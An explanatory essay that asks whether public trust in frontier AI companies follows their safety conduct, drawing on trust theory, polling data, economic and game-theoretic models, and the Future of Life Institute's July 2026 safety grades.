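# Does Public Trust in AI Companies Track Their Safety Conduct?

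## What it would mean for trust to track safety conduct

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which people in many countries now use for work, schoolwork and advice. Almost none of these users can inspect a model or observe the decision to release one, so they rely on the companies. Pollsters regularly ask how much the public trusts those companies, and outside reviewers separately grade them on how well they guard against harm. If the public judged safety conduct well, companies with better grades would be more trusted, and trust would change when a company's behaviour changed.

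"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the list of frontier companies changes. OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok) are on nearly every list, and Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek are on many. Most of them have published a safety framework, a set of rules for which safeguards a model needs once it has certain capabilities. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. Under a typical one, if testers find that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company has to block such requests and guard the model's files against theft before release.

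Besides the framework, safety conduct includes testing, safeguards, disclosure, whether the company keeps its promises, and what it does after an incident. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user or a leak of private conversations. Incidents are only rough evidence about conduct, because a careful company with hundreds of millions of users may have more known incidents than a careless one with few users.

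### Trust and trustworthiness

In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill says that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." Most public discussion calls for more trust, which she considers a stupid aim, since the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of it. Her aim puts trustworthiness first, and she would judge that by competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. Trust is other people's response to trustworthiness, so a company can't rebuild it. A company can only deserve trust and offer usable evidence that it does. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The policy makes the shop vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a good reason to believe what it says about the socks. An AI company would be doing something similar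 if it let outside testers publish whatever they found.

On this view, a rise in public trust is good only if the companies' safety conduct justifies it, and a fall may also be good if the public had trusted them too much.

Researchers studying what goes into such a judgement often use a model from management studies. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control the other party. Willingness separates trust from mere cooperation. For example, an employee whose boss requires them to use a chatbot depends on the company that makes it without necessarily trusting that company.

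This willingness depends on three perceived qualities. Ability is skill in the relevant domain, benevolence is wanting to do the truster good beyond making a profit from it, and integrity is sticking to principles the truster finds acceptable. For an AI company, the questions are whether it knows how to make its models safe, whether it would give up revenue to spare people harm, and whether it does what its safety framework promised. The answers can differ, since a company might mean well and keep every promise but still not know how to control what it builds.

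The model also includes a general readiness to trust that varies from person to person. Mayer and colleagues expected this propensity to matter most before the truster has any information about the other party, and many poll respondents have no information about AI companies. Part of any trust score therefore reflects the respondents rather than the company, which makes polls harder to interpret.

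Mayer and colleagues wrote about one individual's trust in another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers too have dealt mostly with trust between persons. People may not be able to trust a corporation in this sense, only rely on it as they rely on a chair. The philosopher Katherine Hawley distinguished trust from reliance by whether a commitment is involved, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts her example. Someone who simply counts on a friend to bring lunch is relying on the friend, but once the friend has in effect committed to bringing it, a missed lunch can feel like a betrayal. A company that publishes a safety framework has made a commitment, so it seems that people can trust it, at least if they know the framework exists.

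### The chatbot, its maker and the industry

O'Neill points out that the sensible reply to "Do you trust fishmongers?" is "To do what?" She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a person may trust ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet, doubt that OpenAI would delay a profitable release over a failed safety test, and think the AI industry is moving recklessly. Only the doubt about OpenAI is directly about one company's safety conduct.

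Trust in AI companies and trust in AI technologies are related but far from identical. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults that measured the two separately. The company questions covered trust in companies generally, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. These questions come close to asking about benevolence and ability. The technology questions named chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. The two measures correlated at .67, which is strong but leaves more than half of the variation in one unexplained by the other.

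Feelings about a company can also affect feelings about its product. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews with 68 students and teachers at a high school. Participants raised privacy, copyright and accountability as worries about developers, platforms and regulators, and the researchers could mostly separate these worries from views of the system itself. But one participant distrusted generative AI in general because developers had trained models on artists' work without permission.

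Much of the research doesn't separate these targets. YouGov (2026) asked Americans how much they trust AI, without naming a company. *From tools to thieves* (2025) applies the ability, benevolence and integrity scheme to AI itself, and its integrity item is whether AI "will be safe and secure to use", which is a belief about a product. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, had coders mark whether a post expressed trust in "generative AI models or companies", with one category for both.

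Trust scores can vary widely depending on whether a survey asks about a chatbot, its maker or AI companies in general. Morning Consult, a polling firm that sells the brand tracking behind its reports, published US figures for spring 2026 in which ChatGPT scored +18 on net trust (a measure explained below) and its maker, OpenAI, scored +9. "AI companies" as a group scored −14, according to Laughlin (2026) in *The AI Trust Report*. This figure came from a different question, about whether companies can be trusted to use AI responsibly, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the subject and how much to the wording. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warned that survey results depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions. They also found that researchers make too little use of validated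 measures. A chatbot's score is therefore weak evidence of how much people trust its maker, and a score for "AI" is even weaker evidence.

### How pollsters count trust

Morning Consult's standard question is how much people trust a brand to do the right thing. Respondents can give one of two trusting answers ("a lot" or "some"), one of two distrusting ones ("not much" or "not at all"), or say they have no opinion. Net trust is the percentage who give a trusting answer minus the percentage who give a distrusting one. If 30% trust a company, 20% distrust it and 50% have no opinion, its net trust is +10. A company that 55% trust and 45% distrust also scores +10, even though everyone has an opinion of it.

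Any account of trust in AI companies has to allow for the many people who have no opinion of them. In March 2026, *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) asked US registered voters which firms they had heard of. OpenAI got 74%, Anthropic 47% and xAI 15%, while 1.8% claimed to know a company the researchers had invented. Products can be much more familiar than their makers. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of US adults had heard of xAI's chatbot, Grok. People who have heard of a company may still know little about it. Most people in Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) had little to say about particular AI companies because they did not know enough to tell them apart. How many people admit this also depends on the question's wording. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the people leading AI development represent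 the respondent's interests, and included "don't you know enough about it to say" in the question. More people admit ignorance when a question offers that option than when it only lists opinions.

A company that few people know cannot have a net trust score far from zero. When 80% of adults have no opinion, as Laughlin reports for xAI, the score must be between −20 and +20. One remedy is to count only respondents who give a view, or opinion-holders. The usual score is T − D, where T is the percentage who trust the company and D is the percentage who distrust it. The score among opinion-holders is 100 × (T − D) / (T + D). The company with 30% trust and 20% distrust then rises from +10 to +20, and the one that splits the country stays at +10.

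The choice of denominator can greatly change how distrusted a company appears. In Laughlin's data, 11% of all US adults distrust xAI. Among those aware of the company the figure is 37%, which makes it the fifth most distrusted of 3,198 brands, and among those with an opinion of it the figure works out at about 55%. All three figures are correct, but they describe different groups. Opinion-holders differ from the public as a whole. Alvarez and colleagues found that men and people with postgraduate degrees were more likely to have heard of the AI companies. A score among opinion-holders therefore describes people who have been paying attention, and they may be better informed than everyone else, or just more partisan.

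### Three tests and the question of level

Tracking could show up in comparisons between companies, between countries or between dates, and success in one comparison doesn't guarantee success in the others.

If trust tracks safety conduct, people should place more trust in companies that behave better. Testing this requires a measure of conduct that does not itself come from public opinion, and safety grades from outside reviewers are the obvious candidate. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that audit belongs with trust only because a good audit can reveal who is trustworthy. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) cautions that performance indicators are at best surrogates for what people care about, and that officials often choose them because they are easy to measure. A reviewer outside an AI company can count its published documents far more easily than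 check whether its safeguards work. There are also only about ten companies to compare, so one or two unusual cases can create or erase a correlation.

The comparison across countries is hard to interpret because much the same companies operate nearly everywhere. In Laughlin's figures, ChatGPT's net trust runs from +80 in Nigeria to +3 in Canada. OpenAI has one safety framework, so its conduct cannot explain most of that gap unless it treats Nigerians far better than Canadians. People's general propensity to trust, or how useful they find the product, might explain it. A fair test would compare countries where companies' conduct differs, such as those whose people mostly use home-grown models or where a regulator has forced a company to add protections that it does not offer elsewhere.

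Over time, trust in a company should fall after it drops a promise or mishandles an incident, and recover if its conduct improves. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months and found that trust in top management rose after the organisation introduced an appraisal system that staff found more acceptable. The rise came through changes in how employees saw management's ability, benevolence and integrity. Those employees experienced the new system directly, whereas the public hears about a weakened safety framework from the news, if at all. O'Neill argues that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and do some checking of their own, and that disclosing large amounts of information does not enable them to do this. Which company loses trust also matters. If one company's failure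 reduces trust in its rivals just as much, a pattern known as spillover, then people have responded to conduct without distinguishing between the companies.

Any of these comparisons can come out well while the overall amount of trust is badly wrong, and the reverse is also possible. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, distinguishes calibration from resolution for people who work with machines such as autopilots. Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts a system and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely their trust separates better systems from worse ones. With poor resolution, a big difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Both ideas also apply to companies. In the made-up example below, three publics judge four companies that deserve different amounts of trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

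| Company | Trust deserved | Undiscerning public | Wary public | Misled public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 | 52 | 60 | 20 |
| Birch | 60 | 48 | 40 | 40 |
| Cedar | 40 | 48 | 20 | 60 |
| Elm | 20 | 52 | 0 | 80 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Correlation with trust deserved | | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The undiscerning public's trust is exactly right on average, but it doesn't distinguish between the companies. It trusts Elm, the worst of the four, as much as Ash, the best, so Ash gains no goodwill from its extra care. The wary public gives every company 20 points less than it deserves but ranks them correctly, and a company that improved would gain trust. The misled public ranks them in reverse order. A pollster who published only the industry average could not distinguish the misled public from the undiscerning one, and would rate both above the wary public, even though only the wary public's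 trust tracks conduct.

Real data don't include a measure of how much trust each company deserves. Safety grades can rank companies, which is enough to check whether trust follows the same order, but they can't establish whether a net trust of +9 is too high or too low for a company graded C+. Judging that requires deciding how much trust a C+ company ought to get, and people who agree on every fact about the company may still disagree about that. If all the frontier companies handled safety badly, a public that distrusted them all equally would show no resolution but would still have the level of trust about right.

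## Why trust might fail to follow conduct: models from economics and psychology

Users can't inspect how a company guards its models. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses used cars to explain economists' standard model of markets in which buyers can't see what they are getting. The seller knows whether a car is a "lemon", or a bad car, but the buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

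Suppose owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $20,000, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. These proportions come from Akerlof, but the dollar amounts are made up for this example. If buyers could see quality, every car could sell at a price that suited both sides. But if they can't, all the cars have to sell at the same price. If that price is $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $10,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, the average value falls again, and buyers refuse that price too. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

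Nothing so drastic has happened to chatbots, but the same problem of who gets the reward for quality applies. In Akerlof's model, buyers judge every car by the average, so a seller who offers a better one raises the average slightly, and all the other sellers benefit. Suppose the public can't tell ten AI companies apart, and one of them spends heavily on safety and comes to deserve 20 more points of trust on a scale from 0 to 100. If the public correctly notices that the industry has improved on average, trust in each company rises by 2 points. The careful company pays the whole cost and gets a tenth of the benefit. It would do better to cut its safety spending and rely on the trust its rivals earn, and every other company has the same incentive.

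Akerlof lists brand names, along with guarantees and licences, among the remedies for uncertainty about quality. Customers disappointed by a brand can punish it by not buying from it again. AI companies have brands too, but customers can punish only the failures they notice. Someone who uses a chatbot for a month finds out whether the code it writes runs, but not how well the company protects the model from theft.

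### When a good reputation pays

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, modelled firms whose customers discover quality only after buying. A firm with a good name can always cut quality and charge its old price until buyers catch on. To stay honest, it has to earn more from keeping its name than from cashing it in. Suppose good quality costs c to produce and the lowest quality on the market costs c₀, and let r be the interest rate over the time that buyers take to notice a change. The price of the good product must then be

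p = c + r(c − c₀)

The last term is the premium customers pay for the firm's reputation. If careful service costs the firm $100 per customer a year, the worst permitted service costs it $60 and interest is 10% a year, customers who notice poor service within a year need to pay a premium of only $4. If they take ten years to notice, the premium is $64. If they have a one-in-ten chance of noticing each year, it is $40. An earlier version, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives safety features as an example of something buyers find hard to detect even after purchase.

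In this model trust follows conduct after a delay, because a firm's reputation is the quality it supplied earlier. But this only works if somebody pays the premium. People who use a chatbot for free don't, so the reward for care would have to come from business customers or investors, who may not see the care either. A legal minimum standard helps indirectly. In the example, raising the minimum from $60 to $80 halves every premium, because a firm gains less by cheating. Even at best, reputation is an imperfect substitute for seeing quality directly. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) showed that when sellers choose their quality once and for all, they settle on a lower level than they would if buyers were fully informed.

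Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, was more hopeful about goods that customers can judge only imperfectly even after using them. Better firms still end up with more customers, since fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. This probably applies to some of AI companies' conduct. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, some users will notice and tell their friends. But every ordinary customer could be satisfied with a chatbot that has weak safeguards against helping someone build a biological weapon, until someone used it to do so.

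### What an incident should tell the public

People who can't observe care directly can still learn from incidents. How much they should learn follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose the public gives a company a 50% chance of being careful. A careful company has a 10% chance of an incident in any year and a careless one has a 20% chance. After an incident, the probability that the company is careful is

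(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 33%

After a quiet year the same calculation, with 90% and 80% in place of 10% and 20%, gives 53%. So one incident lowers trust by 17 points, one quiet year raises it by 3, and it takes about six quiet years to make up for a single incident. This imbalance arises because quiet years are common at both kinds of company and so are weak evidence of which kind this one is, not because anyone is panicking or being unfair. The imbalance is much larger when incidents are rarer. If the yearly chances were 1% and 2%, a company would need almost 70 quiet years to recover from one incident.

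All this assumes that the public hears of every incident. Suppose instead that the public learns of incidents only when companies disclose them, and that careful companies disclose 90% of theirs while careless ones disclose 30%. The yearly chance of a *reported* incident is then 9% at a careful company and 6% at a careless one.

| What the public learns in a year | Chance at a careful company | Chance at a careless company | Belief that the company is careful |
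|---|---|---|---|
| An incident, when all incidents become public | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| No incident, when all incidents become public | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A reported incident, when companies choose what to disclose | 9% | 6% | 60% |
| No reported incident, when companies choose what to disclose | 91% | 94% | 49% |

Under selective disclosure, a reported incident is evidence that the company is careful, and silence is very weak evidence that it is careless. People who overlook the companies' disclosure habits will cut their trust to 33% after a report and raise it to 53% after a year without one, when they should do the opposite. In an average year, they would trust the careless company slightly more than the careful one.

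Careless companies in the example have twice as many incidents, so disclosing one suggests that a company is careful only if careful companies are more than twice as likely to disclose each incident. If journalists or courts uncover incidents at the same rate at every company, a news story about one suggests carelessness again. To interpret an incident correctly, people therefore need to know how it became public as well as how bad it was.

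### Losing trust and winning it

Psychologists have found that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, reported a study in which participants rated how far each of 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust. Some statements were near opposites, such as good record keeping and poor record keeping. Slovic concluded that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which researchers now call the asymmetry principle. The original article gave only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalyzed the full data and found the same pattern. On a seven-point scale, the bad items lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, and the good ones raised it by 3.07.

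Part of Slovic's explanation is that bad news tends to be about a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, whereas a day of safe operation has no clear number of good events. Slovic also thought that people give bad news more weight and attention. The study can't separate these explanations because it doesn't establish that the good and bad statements were equally informative about the plant. For example, falsified records are strong evidence of bad management, but a well-kept logbook is only weak evidence of good management because one would expect it at almost any plant.

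Later researchers suspected that the choice of industry mattered, since many people already disliked nuclear power and bad news confirmed their view. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that people who already distrusted the nuclear or food industry still trusted it less than others did afterward, whether the news was good or bad. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) examined the question with 396 people in Britain, using genetically modified food as the case. People with clear views for or against it mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good news. This finding is important for AI companies because many people have no settled opinion about them.

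The most direct challenge to this asymmetry came from comparing industries. When Eiser and White described six good and six bad events, bad news affected trust more than good news did for nuclear power, but the pattern reversed for the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. The type of news mattered as well. In a nuclear version with a three-point scale, a bad event moved trust by 1.55 points and a good event by only 0.83, but bad and good policies moved it almost equally, by 1.68 and 1.69. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) concluded that trust in the people who manage risks may be sturdier than Slovic's result suggested. On this evidence, a company that adopts a demanding safety framework might gain more trust than one that goes another year without an accident, provided that people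 hear about the framework and believe it.

These findings all come from questionnaires about imagined or summarised events, and real disasters may change attitudes less than people predict. Eiser surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and surveyed the same people again afterwards. They had become only modestly more opposed to it, and their earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones.

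The asymmetry also appears outside Western countries. In *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, Liang (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,973 people in China. Some saw a news story about a seller of fried dough sticks who changed the frying oil every day, and others saw one about a restaurant manager who had broken food safety rules by leaving old oil in use. Liang then asked participants whether most people in society can be trusted. Compared with no story, the bad story lowered this general trust by 0.43 standard deviations and the good one raised it by 0.23, even though each story was about only one person. The sample was young and highly educated, and the manager's failing may have been more remarkable than the seller's diligence.

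### When rivals share the blame

If a story about one restaurant can lower trust in people generally, a scandal at one AI company could easily lower trust in the others. The clearest evidence on spillover between companies comes from the car industry, where Volkswagen was found in 2015 to have cheated on emissions tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimated that the scandal lowered the value US buyers placed on other German carmakers' cars by $2,057 on average, and reduced those carmakers' annual US sales by 34.6%.

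After a scandal, the guilty company's rivals lose standing by association, but they can also gain customers who leave it. In an earlier version of their study, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that Volkswagen's scandal caused a net loss of about 105,000 vehicle sales, worth $5.2 billion, for BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart. Damage to these companies' reputations outweighed the customers they gained from Volkswagen, and a move away from diesel cars added to the loss. Sales figures combine these effects, so an AI company could gain users from a disgraced rival while losing public trust itself.

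Lower trust in a rival isn't necessarily a mistake. In the earlier example, trust in a company fell from 50% to 33% after an incident. If there is an even chance that a rival works in the same way, and otherwise no connection between them, trust in the rival should fall to about 42%, half as large a drop. So if the public thinks all AI companies train their models under the same commercial pressures, it has some reason to trust them all less after an incident at one. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, however, buyers don't seem to have been reasoning from facts about the rivals. Insurance Journal's *How VW Emissions Scandal Hurt Other German Car Makers' Reputations and Profits* (2019) reports that Google searches about cheating by the other German makers did not jump, but positive sentiment towards them still fell by 3.5 percentage points. The researchers attributed the fall to the association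 with Volkswagen rather than to anything people had learned about the other firms.

German carmakers could do little about their shared nationality. For AI companies, it's less obvious which shared trait would lead people to blame one company for another's failure. A failure at one American chatbot maker might hurt all AI companies, only American ones, or technology firms that make no frontier models.

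### Users, companies and regulators in a game

So far the public has had to judge companies for itself. It could instead rely on a regulator, as airline passengers do, but a regulator may also cut corners. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled this as a game with three kinds of player. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, which the model treats as trusting it. Companies decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators, who might be private auditors, decide whether to pay for enforcement. In this approach, called evolutionary game theory, players copy more successful players of their own kind, so profitable behaviour spreads even if nobody is very rational.

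In one set of simulations by Alalawi and colleagues, a user who adopts a safe system gains 4. A company earns 4 from an adopted product but spends 0.5 if it makes the product safe, and a regulator receives 4 in funding whenever users adopt. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing an unsafe company costs the regulator another 0.5 and the company 1.5. If users don't adopt, nobody earns anything, but companies and regulators still bear any safety and enforcement costs. When users adopt, the payoffs are as follows.

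| Company | Regulator | User's payoff | Company's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

The number ε (epsilon) is the share of the benefit that remains when a system is unsafe. It is negative if an unsafe system does more harm than good.

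In the model, companies choose safety when the regulator enforces the rules, because they then earn 3.5 by being safe and 2.5 by being unsafe. But the regulator does better by not enforcing, whatever companies do, so enforcement dies out and safety disappears with it, however severe the punishment. Users then stay away if ε is negative. If ε is positive, the unsafe product is still worth having and they all adopt it, so full trust with no safety is a stable outcome.

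One of two remedies Alalawi and colleagues tried is a reward for regulators who catch unsafe companies. This can revive enforcement, but once most companies are safe, there are few left to catch, so enforcement lapses and unsafe products return. In some runs this cycle repeats indefinitely. Users trust the product fully throughout, while the companies' conduct alternately improves and worsens.

The other remedy is to let users see each regulator's record and adopt the technology only when that record is good. A regulator that doesn't enforce now gets 0 instead of 4, because users leave and it loses its funding. Enforcing, which yields 3.5, becomes the better choice, so companies comply, and the model can settle into a state where products are safe and everyone trusts them. This stops working if enforcement is too expensive. At a cost of 5, a regulator loses 1 by enforcing even when every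 user adopts and every company is safe. In the model, then, regulation produces deserved trust if users can tell good regulators from bad ones and act on the difference, and if the technology doesn't cost too much to inspect.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, models users who can check on a company repeatedly, at a cost. It defines trust as checking less often, which is narrower than a willingness to rely on a company. Some users check every time, some never do, and some check until they have seen a run of good behaviour and only occasionally after that. A company that sells an unsafe product to a user who checks loses that user after one round. But when every company is behaving well, users who never check do best because they avoid the cost of checking, and others copy them. Unsafe companies can then return unless the penalty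 for being unsafe exceeds the cost of safety. The model has three long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that nearly everyone uses, and safe systems that nearly everyone uses. The safe outcome requires both an adequate penalty and a checking cost low enough that users keep doing some checking.

Neither model is fitted to data, and neither lets users choose between competing AI systems. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, along with the lack of a proper race between companies. The models therefore can't predict whether people should trust OpenAI more than xAI. The conditional-trust result also assumes that a regulator's record is public and correct. If people judge regulators as poorly as they judge companies, their trust in regulators won't follow conduct either.

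### What the models predict

The economic models predict that if people can't see safety conduct, companies with good and bad safety grades should get similar trust scores. Any differences should depend more on how familiar or useful the companies' products are. The gap in trust between companies with good and bad grades should be larger among people who follow the industry closely, or where a credible outsider certifies conduct. A strong link between grades and trust among people who know little about the companies would count against this explanation.

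Spillover should be large. A simple measure is the fall in trust in a company's rivals after an incident, divided by the fall in trust in the company itself. The ratio would be 0 if people blamed only the company responsible and 1 if they blamed all the companies equally. In the Bayesian example it was one half. To measure it, pollsters need to ask about several companies before and after the same incident, because changes in market share can't replace that data.

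Trust should also fall more after a failure than it rises after a comparable improvement. This prediction is less certain than the other two because the size of the gap seems to depend on people's prior opinions. The gap should be widest where the public already dislikes AI companies, as in the United States. In Nigeria, where most people trust ChatGPT, good news might even count for more than bad, as it did for the pharmaceutical industry.

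## Audits and scorecards: how the companies have behaved

To test those predictions, researchers need a record of safety conduct that doesn't come from opinion polls. The best-known one is the AI Safety Index, a report card that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes twice a year. The institute has a stake in the result because it runs a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. It also organised a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can control it.

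### How the institute arrives at a grade

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is a practice or outcome on which staff collect evidence. Thirty-five come from the previous edition, published in December 2025, and the two new ones cover serious incidents and military use.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider |
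|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, user privacy, response to serious incidents |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies risks, and which safeguards it ties to them |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
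| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published rules for model behaviour, incident reports, positions on safety laws |

Staff chose the companies that had the most capable models on a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026 and were still investing in frontier AI, and they included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

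Staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public sources, such as companies' technical reports, policies and benchmark results, news stories, and other groups' assessments. They also sent every company 35 questions about matters that companies seldom disclose, such as financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not.

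Seven reviewers then read the evidence. Six are academics who work on AI or its governance, and the seventh is the president of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer gave the companies letter grades only in the domains that matched their expertise, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute asked them to apply an absolute standard, so a company's grade shouldn't rise just because a rival gets worse.

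Finally, the institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, so every domain counts equally, although Information Sharing has ten indicators and Existential Safety only four. The overall letter grades appear to be rounded down. Anthropic scored 2.66, just below the 2.7 needed for a B−, and received a C+, which starts at 2.3.

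### The grades of July 2026

| Company | Overall | Change since December 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
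| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | New | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind form a clear leading group. Google DeepMind and Meta are 0.69 points apart, slightly more than Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The three failing companies come from three different continents. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

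Even the leading companies have serious gaps in their safety practices. The reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override its internal safety advisers, and they couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind can stop a release that executives want. None of the nine companies ran controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people to cause harm, and almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after the company's own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Every company got its lowest or joint-lowest grade in Existential Safety.

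Outside the leading group, Meta earned part of its grade for a new and more detailed safety framework, but reviewers marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. xAI's framework has some numerical thresholds but no rule for what happens to a release if a model crosses one.

Since December, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta needed only a small improvement to overtake two companies, because 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). xAI's loss of half a grade point is more significant. DeepSeek lost slightly more but dropped only one place because it was already near the bottom.

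OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. A single reviewer could cause a change of that size. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them gives a C instead of a B, the domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by 0.04. One passage of the institute's report still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+. The institute also added a reviewer and the two new indicators between the two editions, so small changes in score are weak evidence that a company changed its behaviour.

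### Promises to pause

In many safety frameworks, companies have promised to stop developing or releasing a model if they cannot make it safe enough. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if necessary, but version 3.0 of its framework commits it only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. A reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board." OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. According to one reviewer, Google DeepMind's revisions to its framework effectively cancelled its earlier pause commitments.

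Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made this criticism seven months before the institute did. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they found that some companies had revised their frameworks to make commitments vaguer or weaker without clearly explaining why. They also warned that standards could slip across the industry if several companies measure their own risk against their competitors'.

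The companies' frameworks contain part of their side of the argument. OpenAI's framework lets the company loosen a safeguard in response to a rival only if this doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's framework separates what the company will do by itself from a more demanding set of recommendations for the industry. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three attached the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time and on terms that everyone can verify.

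The disagreement is about what a lone pause would achieve. If rivals carried on, a company that paused might give up its lead to a less careful one. But if each company waits for the others, nobody pauses, and the promise no longer restrains anyone. Either way, the companies have changed what they promised, which matters for integrity as Mayer and colleagues define it. Someone who had trusted Anthropic because of its pledge to pause would have good reason to reconsider, even if they found the new policy sensible.

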